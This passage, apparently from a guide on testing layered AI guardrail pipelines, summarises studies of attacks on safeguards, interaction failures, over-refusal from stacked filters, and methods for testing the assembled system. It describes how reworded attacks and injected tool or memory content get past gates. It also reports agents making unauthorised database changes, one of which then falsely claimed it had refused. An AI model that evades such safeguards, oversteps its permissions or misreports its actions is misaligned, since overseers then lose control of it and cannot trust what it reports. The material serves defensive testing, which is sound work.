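To compare the safeguards on the same prompts, the researchers collected 800 prompts from all the searches and tested every safeguard on each. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so the user always received the unprotected model's reply. Two more safeguards changed almost nothing. A builder who saw only the perfect correlation might remove either the filter or the probe as a duplicate and keep the other, although neither helped against this attack. Testing the model with no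 safeguard on the same prompts shows whether two perfectly correlated safeguards block the same attacks or block nothing.

### The attack on the assembled pipeline

The assembled pipeline applied the any-block rule in a fixed order, starting with the two text filters, then the probes and the guard model, and finally the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model generates its reply. For each combination, Alotaibi and colleagues compared the success rate of a direct attack with a predicted rate, which was the share of tasks on which the separate attacks on its members all succeeded.

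| Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With all seven, too few attacks succeeded for the comparison to be very informative. In the other five cases, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than expected from the parts, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps.

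Multiplying the six individual rates would have predicted about 14%, much further from the measured 57%. Multiplication treats the rates as independent, and it counts the model's own refusals six times, because the attack fails on 26% of attempts even with no safeguard. The 47% prediction avoids both problems by counting the tasks on which the attacks actually overlapped, but it is still too low.

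The researchers attribute the remaining gap to interactions between the safeguards. Another explanation is the randomness of the search. With no safeguard at all, each run of the attack succeeds at 74% of tasks, and the correlation between runs is 0.62. The formula then gives

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

for the share of tasks at which two runs both succeed. Comparing separate runs in this way lowers the figure by seven points even when no safeguards are present to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points, so search randomness could account for most of them. With six separate runs, the effect should be larger still.

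The earlier version also reported a prediction error in the opposite direction. The prediction from the parts was 19% for a six-member pipeline without the guard model, but the direct attack found no successful prompt. The researchers changed the random choices, the thresholds and the grading between versions. These results are good evidence that separate attacks are a poor predictor of a combined attack, but not that stacking always makes the prediction too optimistic or that an interaction failure causes the error.

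These results also limit the general claim that correlated stages still help. None of the four pairs did measurably better than its stronger member alone. The six-member pipeline did, lowering attack success from 65% to 57%, but this was less than half the improvement predicted from its parts.

### Refusals that no part produces alone

The results for harmless requests are stronger evidence of an interaction, because the researchers sent the same requests every time and no search was involved. Of the 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The assembled pipeline refused the same 60 plus another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83.

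Those 23 refusals are interaction failures. The any-block rule can't have produced them by combining the separate verdicts, because every separate verdict was to answer. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute them to the two safeguards that change how the model generates its reply. The priming prompt adds an instruction before the request, and the aggregator replaces the request with several altered copies. Together they can make the model refuse requests that it answers with either one alone. The probes then read activations from this altered generation process.

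If this explanation is right, the extra refusals are a form of double-blocking, but the researchers did not test it by removing the safeguards one at a time. They did run the pipeline without the guard model, and it refused 82 requests, compared with the 56 predicted from its parts, so the guard model is not the main cause. The earlier version of the study found a similar gap, with 81 refusals compared with a predicted 52.

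If the seven safeguards refused independently, they would produce 81 refusals, close to the measured 83. The match is a coincidence, because two errors cancel out. The safeguards refuse many of the same requests, which lowers the total to 60, and the interactions then raise it to 83. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is correct.

The researchers also sent 400 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. For 90% of these, at least one safeguard refused when run by itself, and the assembled pipeline refused 99.5%. The guard model alone refused 35%. On the matched requests, adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised refusals from 26% to 83%, while attack success fell only from 3% to 2%, a difference well within chance.

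### Costs that do add up

Some properties of a pipeline are easier to predict. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four safeguards for an AI agent's long-term memory when the agent is not under attack. One looked for known attack phrases, one checked where each message came from, one used a language model to screen messages before storage, and one used a model to reject suspicious memories when the agent retrieved them.

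The two simple checks added no tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for text. The model-based checks added 1.5% and 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%, exactly the sum of their separate increases. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any single safeguard or from all four together, although the test could not rule out losses of a few percentage points.

This does not contradict the refusal results, because the memory safeguards rarely did anything and so had little opportunity to affect one another. The two simple checks never blocked a message, the screening model blocked 0.4% of messages, and the check at retrieval rejected 2.2% of the memories it read.

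Even so, combining the safeguards introduced a fault that none of them had alone. When Bhowmik first combined them, the software wrapped them around one another in a way that cut the retrieval check off from the memory store. The stack crashed on every question, so the fault was obvious and easy to repair, but if it had failed silently, the results might have looked valid.

### A different attack and a different model

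A prediction from the parts also requires a miss rate for each part, and that rate can change with the attack. Alotaibi and colleagues repeated their tests with a second kind of attack, in which a language model proposed the prompts. The guard model, by far the strongest safeguard, let through 3% of the first kind of attack and 19% of the second, even though the second tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The other safeguards let through fewer attacks of the second kind, which may be because it tried fewer prompts.

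If a pipeline's safety depends on one strong stage, any uncertainty about that stage therefore applies to the whole pipeline. A calculation based on the 3% would have been too low by a factor of six for the second attack. Alotaibi and colleagues also cite published attacks that have defeated guardrail pipelines one stage at a time.

Repeating the test with Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, partly confirmed the earlier results. Without the guard model, the combined safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the parts. The strongest of the six let through 5.3% on its own, so stacking brought no measurable benefit. Search randomness is again a possible cause of the gap, and a larger one here, because separate runs of the attack agreed less often on this model.

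The tests on Llama 2 could not confirm the other results. With all seven safeguards in place, none of the 300 attacks got through, which left nothing to compare with a prediction. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded so rarely that the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 across pairs of runs. The extra refusals could not be checked either, because the unprotected model already refused half of the 100 harmless requests and the safeguards' separate refusals covered all of them, so the assembled pipeline could not refuse any more.

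The mid-layer probe's block rate on Llama 2 also overstates how much protection the probe added. It blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but the model itself would have refused nearly all of those.

Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are small and weak by the standards of late 2026. The study covered only single requests, not attacks that develop over several messages. It also tested the seven safeguards in only one order, and the researchers caution that another order would make a different system. The figures of 57% and 83% therefore describe one pipeline around one old model, and the gaps between the parts and the whole could be much larger or smaller in a current pipeline.

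## Testing the assembled pipeline

Separate measurements cannot reliably predict how the stages behave together, so a builder has to run the assembled pipeline on a set of harmful and harmless requests and compare each result with the expected one. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, points out that a thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine the correct output for each.

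The expected result of each guardrail pipeline test should include which stage ought to act. If the model refuses a request that the judge should have blocked, the user is safe, but the judge has failed the test.

The tests below start with cheap ones, which find wiring faults, and end with deliberate attacks on the whole system.

### Covering every route

The builder sends at least one plainly harmful request and one harmless request along every route and checks which stages ran. The routes include typed text, files, tool results and stored memory, and each needs testing with both whole and streamed replies. These tests expose missing checks. For example, some gateways apply no output guardrails to streamed replies.

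AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a trade podcast's checklist, warns that a background task may still have permission to call the model directly, bypassing the pipeline. A builder should attempt such a call and confirm that the system rejects it. The checklist also recommends running one continuous session with a blocked prompt, a safe prompt whose reply gets blocked, and a forbidden tool call. This shows whether the application recovers after each block.

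Each route also needs test requests that resemble what it normally carries. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, but only 54% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The guardrail blocked a similar share of harmless cases in both tests, 9% and 10%. Testing it only on typed requests would have badly overstated how well it protects an agent.

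### Testing combinations of settings

If a builder can switch each of the running example's five stages on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 configurations. A covering array is a smaller set of runs that still includes every combination of any two settings, or any three. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give six as the smallest number of runs that covers every pair of five on/off settings. One such array, built by a method from their survey, is:

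| Run | Masker | Filter | Scorer | Judge | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | On | On | On |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The builder sends the full set of requests through every configuration. In run 2, the harassing post about a former colleague gets through because the judge receives a placeholder instead of the name. In runs 5 and 6, the judge receives the name and blocks the post, which suggests that the masker causes the failure in run 2.

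Run 1 has no guardrails, so it also serves as a control. The six runs do not include the complete pipeline, so the builder has to add it as a seventh.

Covering every combination of three settings takes ten runs. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how many settings it takes to trigger a typical fault. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. No failure in any system they examined needed more than six. They warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. These figures come from ordinary software, such as web browsers and medical devices, so the shares may differ for guardrails.

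The savings grow with the number of settings. A five-step flow in LiteLLM's flow builder has ten settings with four possible actions each, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, though many would make no sense. According to the NIST guide, 151 tests can cover every combination of values for any three of ten four-value settings. Random selection would need more than 900 tests to do the same.

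A threshold can take any value in a range, so the builder has to choose a few to test, such as the current setting and one value on each side of it.

### Testing different orders

Covering arrays don't account for the order of the stages. If all five stages could run in any position, there would be 5! = 120 orders. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced sequence covering arrays for this problem. In a three-way array, any three events appear in all six possible orders across the tests, though other events may come between them.

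Testing any order of the guardrails and its reverse covers both orders of every pair, because if A comes before B in one, B comes before A in the other. In the earlier comparison of orders for the masker, filter and judge, the pipeline gets three of the four invented requests wrong with the masker first and the fourth wrong in the reverse order, so the two runs expose all four errors.

Some faults depend on the order of three or more events. For five events, Kuhn and colleagues cover every three-way order with 8 tests and every four-way order with 29. In the running example, the output check has to stay after the model, which leaves four movable stages. These can run in 24 orders, but six tests cover every three-way order among them.

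The researchers developed the method for a critical system in which operators connect several devices to a laptop by hand. Its eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct. The team began with a 12-test array for seven of the steps and adjusted it because some of its orders were impossible, such as running a scan before opening the application. The tests found several errors that the order of any two steps could not explain, so testing only one order and its reverse might have missed them.

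Testing different guardrail orders is useful when the order has not been decided or when administrators can change it later. Before these tests, the read and write test and the analysis of fixed rules can eliminate reorderings that cannot produce different results.

### Removing one stage at a time

To find out what a stage contributes, the builder runs the complete pipeline, runs it again without that stage, and compares both with a run that has no guardrails. Without the run that has no guardrails, the builder cannot tell whether the pipeline is strong or the model would have refused anyway.

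Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, did this for a system of several AI agents working together. One agent plans, others carry out steps of the task with tools and stored memory, and another writes the answer. Guardrails called gates check text as it moves between these parts of the system. Each gate measures how closely each sentence resembles 20 known attack phrases, then passes, shortens or blocks the text.

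The researchers removed the gates one at a time and measured how often malicious instructions in the user's message succeeded. Each figure comes from 30 cases. GPT-5 ran behind a filter from its cloud provider, Azure, while the small Qwen and Llama models ran without one.

| Configuration | GPT-5 | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 33% | 80% | 77% |
| All gates | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Input gate removed | 13% | 73% | 77% |
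| One other gate removed | 3–13% | 3% | 10% |

On Qwen and Llama, removing the input gate raised attack success almost to the undefended level, while removing any other gate changed nothing. The GPT-5 results are too noisy to rank the gates. With all gates in place, 2 of 30 attacks succeeded in this experiment, but 5 of 30 succeeded in the main one.

The experiment covered only attacks in the user's message, so it would be a mistake to delete every gate except the first based on this table alone. In a separate test, the gate on tool results blocked all 30 attacks of another kind with all five models tested.

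Even there, a perfect block count overstates how much the gate changed the outcome. With no gates, at most 2 of the 30 tool attacks succeeded on any model. Hossain and colleagues recorded what stopped each of 90 attacks through tools and memory:

| Model and system | Gates | Azure's filter | The model | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no gates | – | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5, all gates | 32 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
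| Llama, no gates | – | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama, all gates | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attack success is zero in all four systems, but different parts provide the protection. Hossain and colleagues call protection from the model or the cloud provider "borrowed safety", because it may disappear when the developer changes either one. On this view, a gate that adds no protection today may still be worth keeping in case that happens.

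Removing one stage at a time can also make two stages that catch the same requests look useless. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still catches those requests, but removing both would let them through. The builder should therefore test the pipeline without both stages before deleting either.

The same procedure works for harmless requests. For example, it could help explain the 23 refusals that only Alotaibi and colleagues' assembled pipeline produced, by showing which removals make them disappear.

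### Making the guardrails fail

A pipeline's settings for failing open or closed take effect only when something goes wrong, so ordinary tests may never exercise them. The builder has to cause the errors deliberately. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a check that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, provides a ready list of four:

- **Timeout:** the classifier does not answer within the limit, which is ten seconds by default.
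- **Unreadable answer:** the answer is not in the expected format or contains no decision.
- **Service error:** the network, the login or the service itself fails.
- **Unknown verdict:** the answer has the right format but contains a decision that the software does not recognise.

PolicyGuard blocks the prompt in all four cases. Another pipeline might deliberately let some requests through, so the test should compare the result with the builder's choice for that stage. It should also confirm that the remaining stages still run and that the log records an error instead of an ordinary pass or block. LiteLLM's test tool helps because it reports errors separately and shows the action taken at each step.

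*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on a safety gate for robots controlled by language models, adds missing fields and outdated information to the list of errors. It also warns that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not fall back to carrying out the model's original command. A test that makes the gate return errors would miss this fault, because the gate is still running, so the builder also has to test with the gate shut down completely.

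Failing closed can itself be dangerous if it blocks actions that people need in an emergency. AuthGuard-R addresses this by allowing a small set of pre-approved actions, such as stopping movement or calling a person, under a separate policy. The outage test should check that these actions still work and that all other actions are blocked.

Code that misreads a valid verdict may raise no error. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a test that measured a block rate of zero for a guardrail that blocks almost everything. The software calculated the verdict from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" at the first position of the answer, but this guardrail writes two line breaks before its verdict. The researchers now check that the probabilities of the two words add up to nearly 1 at the position they read. A simpler precaution for any pipeline is to include a request that the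 guardrail is known to block, and to stop the test if that request gets through.

### Running whole conversations

Faults in shared state may appear only after a particular series of events, so single-request tests miss them. Network engineers face the same problem with devices that remember earlier traffic. For example, a network might send a computer's traffic to a slower, more thorough inspection after ten failed connection attempts. Testing that rule requires generating all ten failed attempts.

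Fayaz, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *BUZZ*, automated such tests in three steps:

1. BUZZ builds a simplified model of the network, in which each device has a set of states and rules for moving between them.
2. It searches the model for a sequence of traffic that reaches the state a policy refers to, such as "alarm raised".
3. It sends that traffic through the real network and checks whether it takes the route the policy requires.

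BUZZ found several faults that have close counterparts in guardrails. In one system, the first few malicious packets got through because the network needed time to react to the alarm. In another, the network moved a computer's traffic to a second monitor without transferring the count of connections it had already made. The computer's total exceeded the limit, but the count on each monitor stayed below it, so the limit never took effect. In a third, replies from a cache bypassed the monitoring device.

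In the researchers' scenarios, two random test generators found no suitable sequence within 48 hours, while BUZZ took less than two minutes even for a network with 600 switches.

A builder can do the same by writing a test conversation for each state that matters. Most of the conversations below test for the shared-state faults discussed earlier, and the last adapts BUZZ's lost-count example.

| Conversation | Correct result | Fault it can expose |
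|---|---|---|
| A blocked question, then an unrelated harmless one | The second question gets an answer | The blocked text or the refusal stays in the history |
| Two users ask about different people at the same time | Each reply contains the right name | The masker mixes the users' lists |
| The same short message in a harmless and a harmful conversation | An answer in one, a block in the other | The cache key leaves out the conversation |
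| A harmful request that develops over several messages | The pipeline stops it | A stage reads only the latest message |
| Repeated violations while the conversation moves to another server | The count continues and triggers escalation | Each server keeps its own count |

Longer conversations soon produce too many combinations to test every one. Kuhn (2023) discusses test sets that extend covering arrays to a series of inputs by covering every combination of a chosen number of values across the series.

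BUZZ's method suits the parts of a pipeline that follow fixed rules, such as counters, caches and escalation limits. It cannot predict how a model judge will respond to a conversation, so the builder has to run those conversations and grade the results. Fayaz and colleagues also chose a method that reports only real violations but may miss some, so a clean result does not prove that a network has no faults.

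### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

The false refusal rate needs its own test on the complete pipeline, because a guardrail that blocks everything would pass every test above that uses harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues found that no attack succeeded at the strictest threshold they tried, but the gates blocked all 30 requests. They therefore recommend reporting attack success together with the false refusal rate.

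The test set should contain ordinary requests from the application's own users and harmless requests that sound dangerous. AI in Testing Daily's checklist also includes conversations of several sentences, because context can sharply change a guardrail's score.

For each refusal, the log should record which stage caused it and what text that stage received. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) shows the value of such records. In this study, language models proposed changes to how a system distributed web requests among servers, and fixed limits prevented extreme changes. The logs kept each proposal next to the one the system carried out, so the researchers could count every intervention. The limits applied to 1.63% of decisions overall, but that average hides the difference between one small model, at 5.2%, and the best large ones,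 at zero.

Before turning on blocking, a team can run the guardrails in an observe-only mode, such as TrueFoundry's Audit setting. Every stage then returns a verdict on every request, so the team can see which stages flag the same harmless requests. This overlap isn't visible when the pipeline stops at the first block.

Observe-only mode also hides some interaction failures. If nothing is blocked, the conversation contains no refusal message that could trigger a judge. The malware question that led to double-blocking would look like a single false alarm. A team still needs to test with blocking switched on, for example with a small group of users, before relying on the observed rates.

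### Commissioning attacks on the whole pipeline

The tests so far use known requests, but a real attacker changes the request after each refusal. Hossain and colleagues' gates stopped most direct attacks on the two small models. When the attacker reworded the instructions, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen and 57% on Llama, almost the same rates as with no gates, so their main test alone would have made the system look much safer than it is.

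Testers should attack the complete pipeline and adapt to its replies. Their report should state who they were, what they knew about the guardrails, and how many hours and attempts they had. It should also state how many attacks succeeded and what counted as a success. A result of "no successful attacks" has little meaning without this information, since one afternoon of casual attempts and 1,700 hours of expert work could both produce it.

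Even a long search covers only a small part of all possible text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used mathematical analysis instead of sample attacks to study three classifiers for toxic language. For every region of harmful content it defined, it found points that the classifier would wrongly accept. This shows that weaknesses can exist where a test has found none. However, the researchers trained these classifiers themselves, and the result does not estimate how often a user would encounter such a point.

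### What zero failures in 300 trials shows

Suppose testers make 300 attempts against the running example and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were *u*, the chance of *n* independent attempts all failing would be (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *u* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 attempts, this gives 0.99%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 1%.

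| Attempts with no success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for very small samples. For five attempts, it gives 60%, while the exact value is 45.1% (Khurdi, 2026, *No Task Fails Every Time*).

If 300 attempts at an attack all fail, that is good evidence that this kind of attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time, but not that it never succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.5%, there would still be a 22% chance that all 300 attempts would fail, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about five successes.

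The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. None of the 300 attacks on Llama 2 got through Alotaibi and colleagues' complete pipeline, but these were three attempts at each of 100 harmful tasks. If the three attempts at a task always had the same result, the test would contain only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 3%. The correct limit is somewhere between 1%, the figure for 300 independent trials, and 3%.

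Nor does the limit extend to other attacks, other models or later versions of the pipeline.

Comparing two versions of a pipeline also requires enough cases. When the same requests go through both versions, only those whose result changes help show whether one version is better. In Hossain and colleagues' main experiment, successful attacks on GPT-5 fell from 10 of 30 without the gates to 5 of 30 with them. Six attacks succeeded only without the gates, and one succeeded only with them. If the gates had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time, so the improvement could easily be chance. On Qwen, the split was 23 to 0, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

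### Repeating runs and checking the grader

Testing each request once is not enough if any part of the pipeline can answer the same request differently. Khurdi had AI agents with access to company databases repeat the same tasks many times and recorded every unauthorised change that could not properly be undone. No combination of model and task caused damage on every run. In the main set, 13 combinations sometimes caused damage, and a single run of these missed the problem 80% of the time on average.

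The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, it takes about 18 runs for the chance of seeing no damage to fall below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the 80% does not describe agents in general. The same calculation of how many runs are needed applies to any intermittent fault, including a judge that blocks a given request on most runs but not all.

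The grading method can also hide failures. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, a Llama model made a forbidden change to the database and then said it had refused. A grader who read only the conversation would have counted 12 safe refusals. Khurdi found the damage by comparing the database before and after each run. A pipeline that controls tools needs the same kind of check, such as confirming whether an email left the system instead of relying on the model's reply.

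When no such record exists, a person or a model has to grade the replies, and the grading instructions matter. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement between two model graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.90 with their normal instructions. With vaguer instructions, it fell to 0.06 on the GPT-5 outputs but stayed above 0.7 on the other two models' outputs.

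Grading errors can greatly distort the measured rate of rare failures. If a grader marks 1% of safe results as failures, 1,000 safe results produce about ten false reports, which could outnumber the real failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean attempts doubles to about 2%. People should check every reported failure and a random sample of the results the grader marked safe.

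### Retesting after a change

Changing the model, a threshold or the order of the guardrails can invalidate earlier test results. By Hossain and colleagues' figures, a team that moved from GPT-5 behind Azure's filter to one of the small models without a filter would still see success rates near zero for tool and memory attacks. But in a system without gates, the success rate for malicious instructions in the user's message would rise from a third to about four fifths. A team that repeated only the tool tests would miss this increase.

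A small change to a threshold can have a large effect. On Qwen, lowering the gates' threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 cut attack success from 30% to 3%. After such a change, the team has to rerun the harmless requests as well as the attacks.

After the order of stages changes, the team should retest each stage that now receives different text, as well as the complete pipeline. After an update to the gateway software, it should recheck every route and every deliberate error, because defaults may have changed. Keeping the requests, expected results and test conversations in an automated suite makes this practical. The adversarial test is harder to repeat, so the team should at least rerun the attacks that came closest to success.

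### Records to request before accepting a pipeline

A reviewer who did not build the pipeline depends on the records from these tests. For example, a pause and a crash left some of Khurdi's early test files without a full record of the software versions, which Khurdi could not reconstruct later. The 80% figure comes from those files.

| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the models and software, with all thresholds, settings and the order of stages | Whether the tests used the pipeline that will go live |
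| The text each stage received, for every route | Missing, mislabelled or rewritten content |
| The configurations and orders tested, with expected results | Which combinations nobody tested |
| Results with each stage removed and with no guardrails | What each stage adds to the model's own refusals |
| The response to each deliberate error | Whether each stage fails open or closed as intended |
| Test conversations and their results | Faults in history, caches and counters |
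| Refusals of harmless requests, by stage | The false refusal rate and its causes |
| The attackers' knowledge, time, attempts and successes | How much a clean result means |
| The number of repeated runs and the grading method, with human checks | How uncertain the rates are |

Records of what each stage received may contain personal data, so the team should use invented names and account numbers in the tests. The reviewer should also check that the tests were run after the last threshold change, because any earlier test was run on a different pipeline.

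A pipeline with complete records can still contain faults. Tests of two or three settings at a time may miss a failure that needs a particular combination of four, and test conversations cover only the states that somebody thought of. After the tests, a cloud provider may change its own filter, which the developer can neither inspect nor control. The expected results may also be wrong, because if the team believes that a harmful request is harmless, every stage can let it through and the test will still pass.
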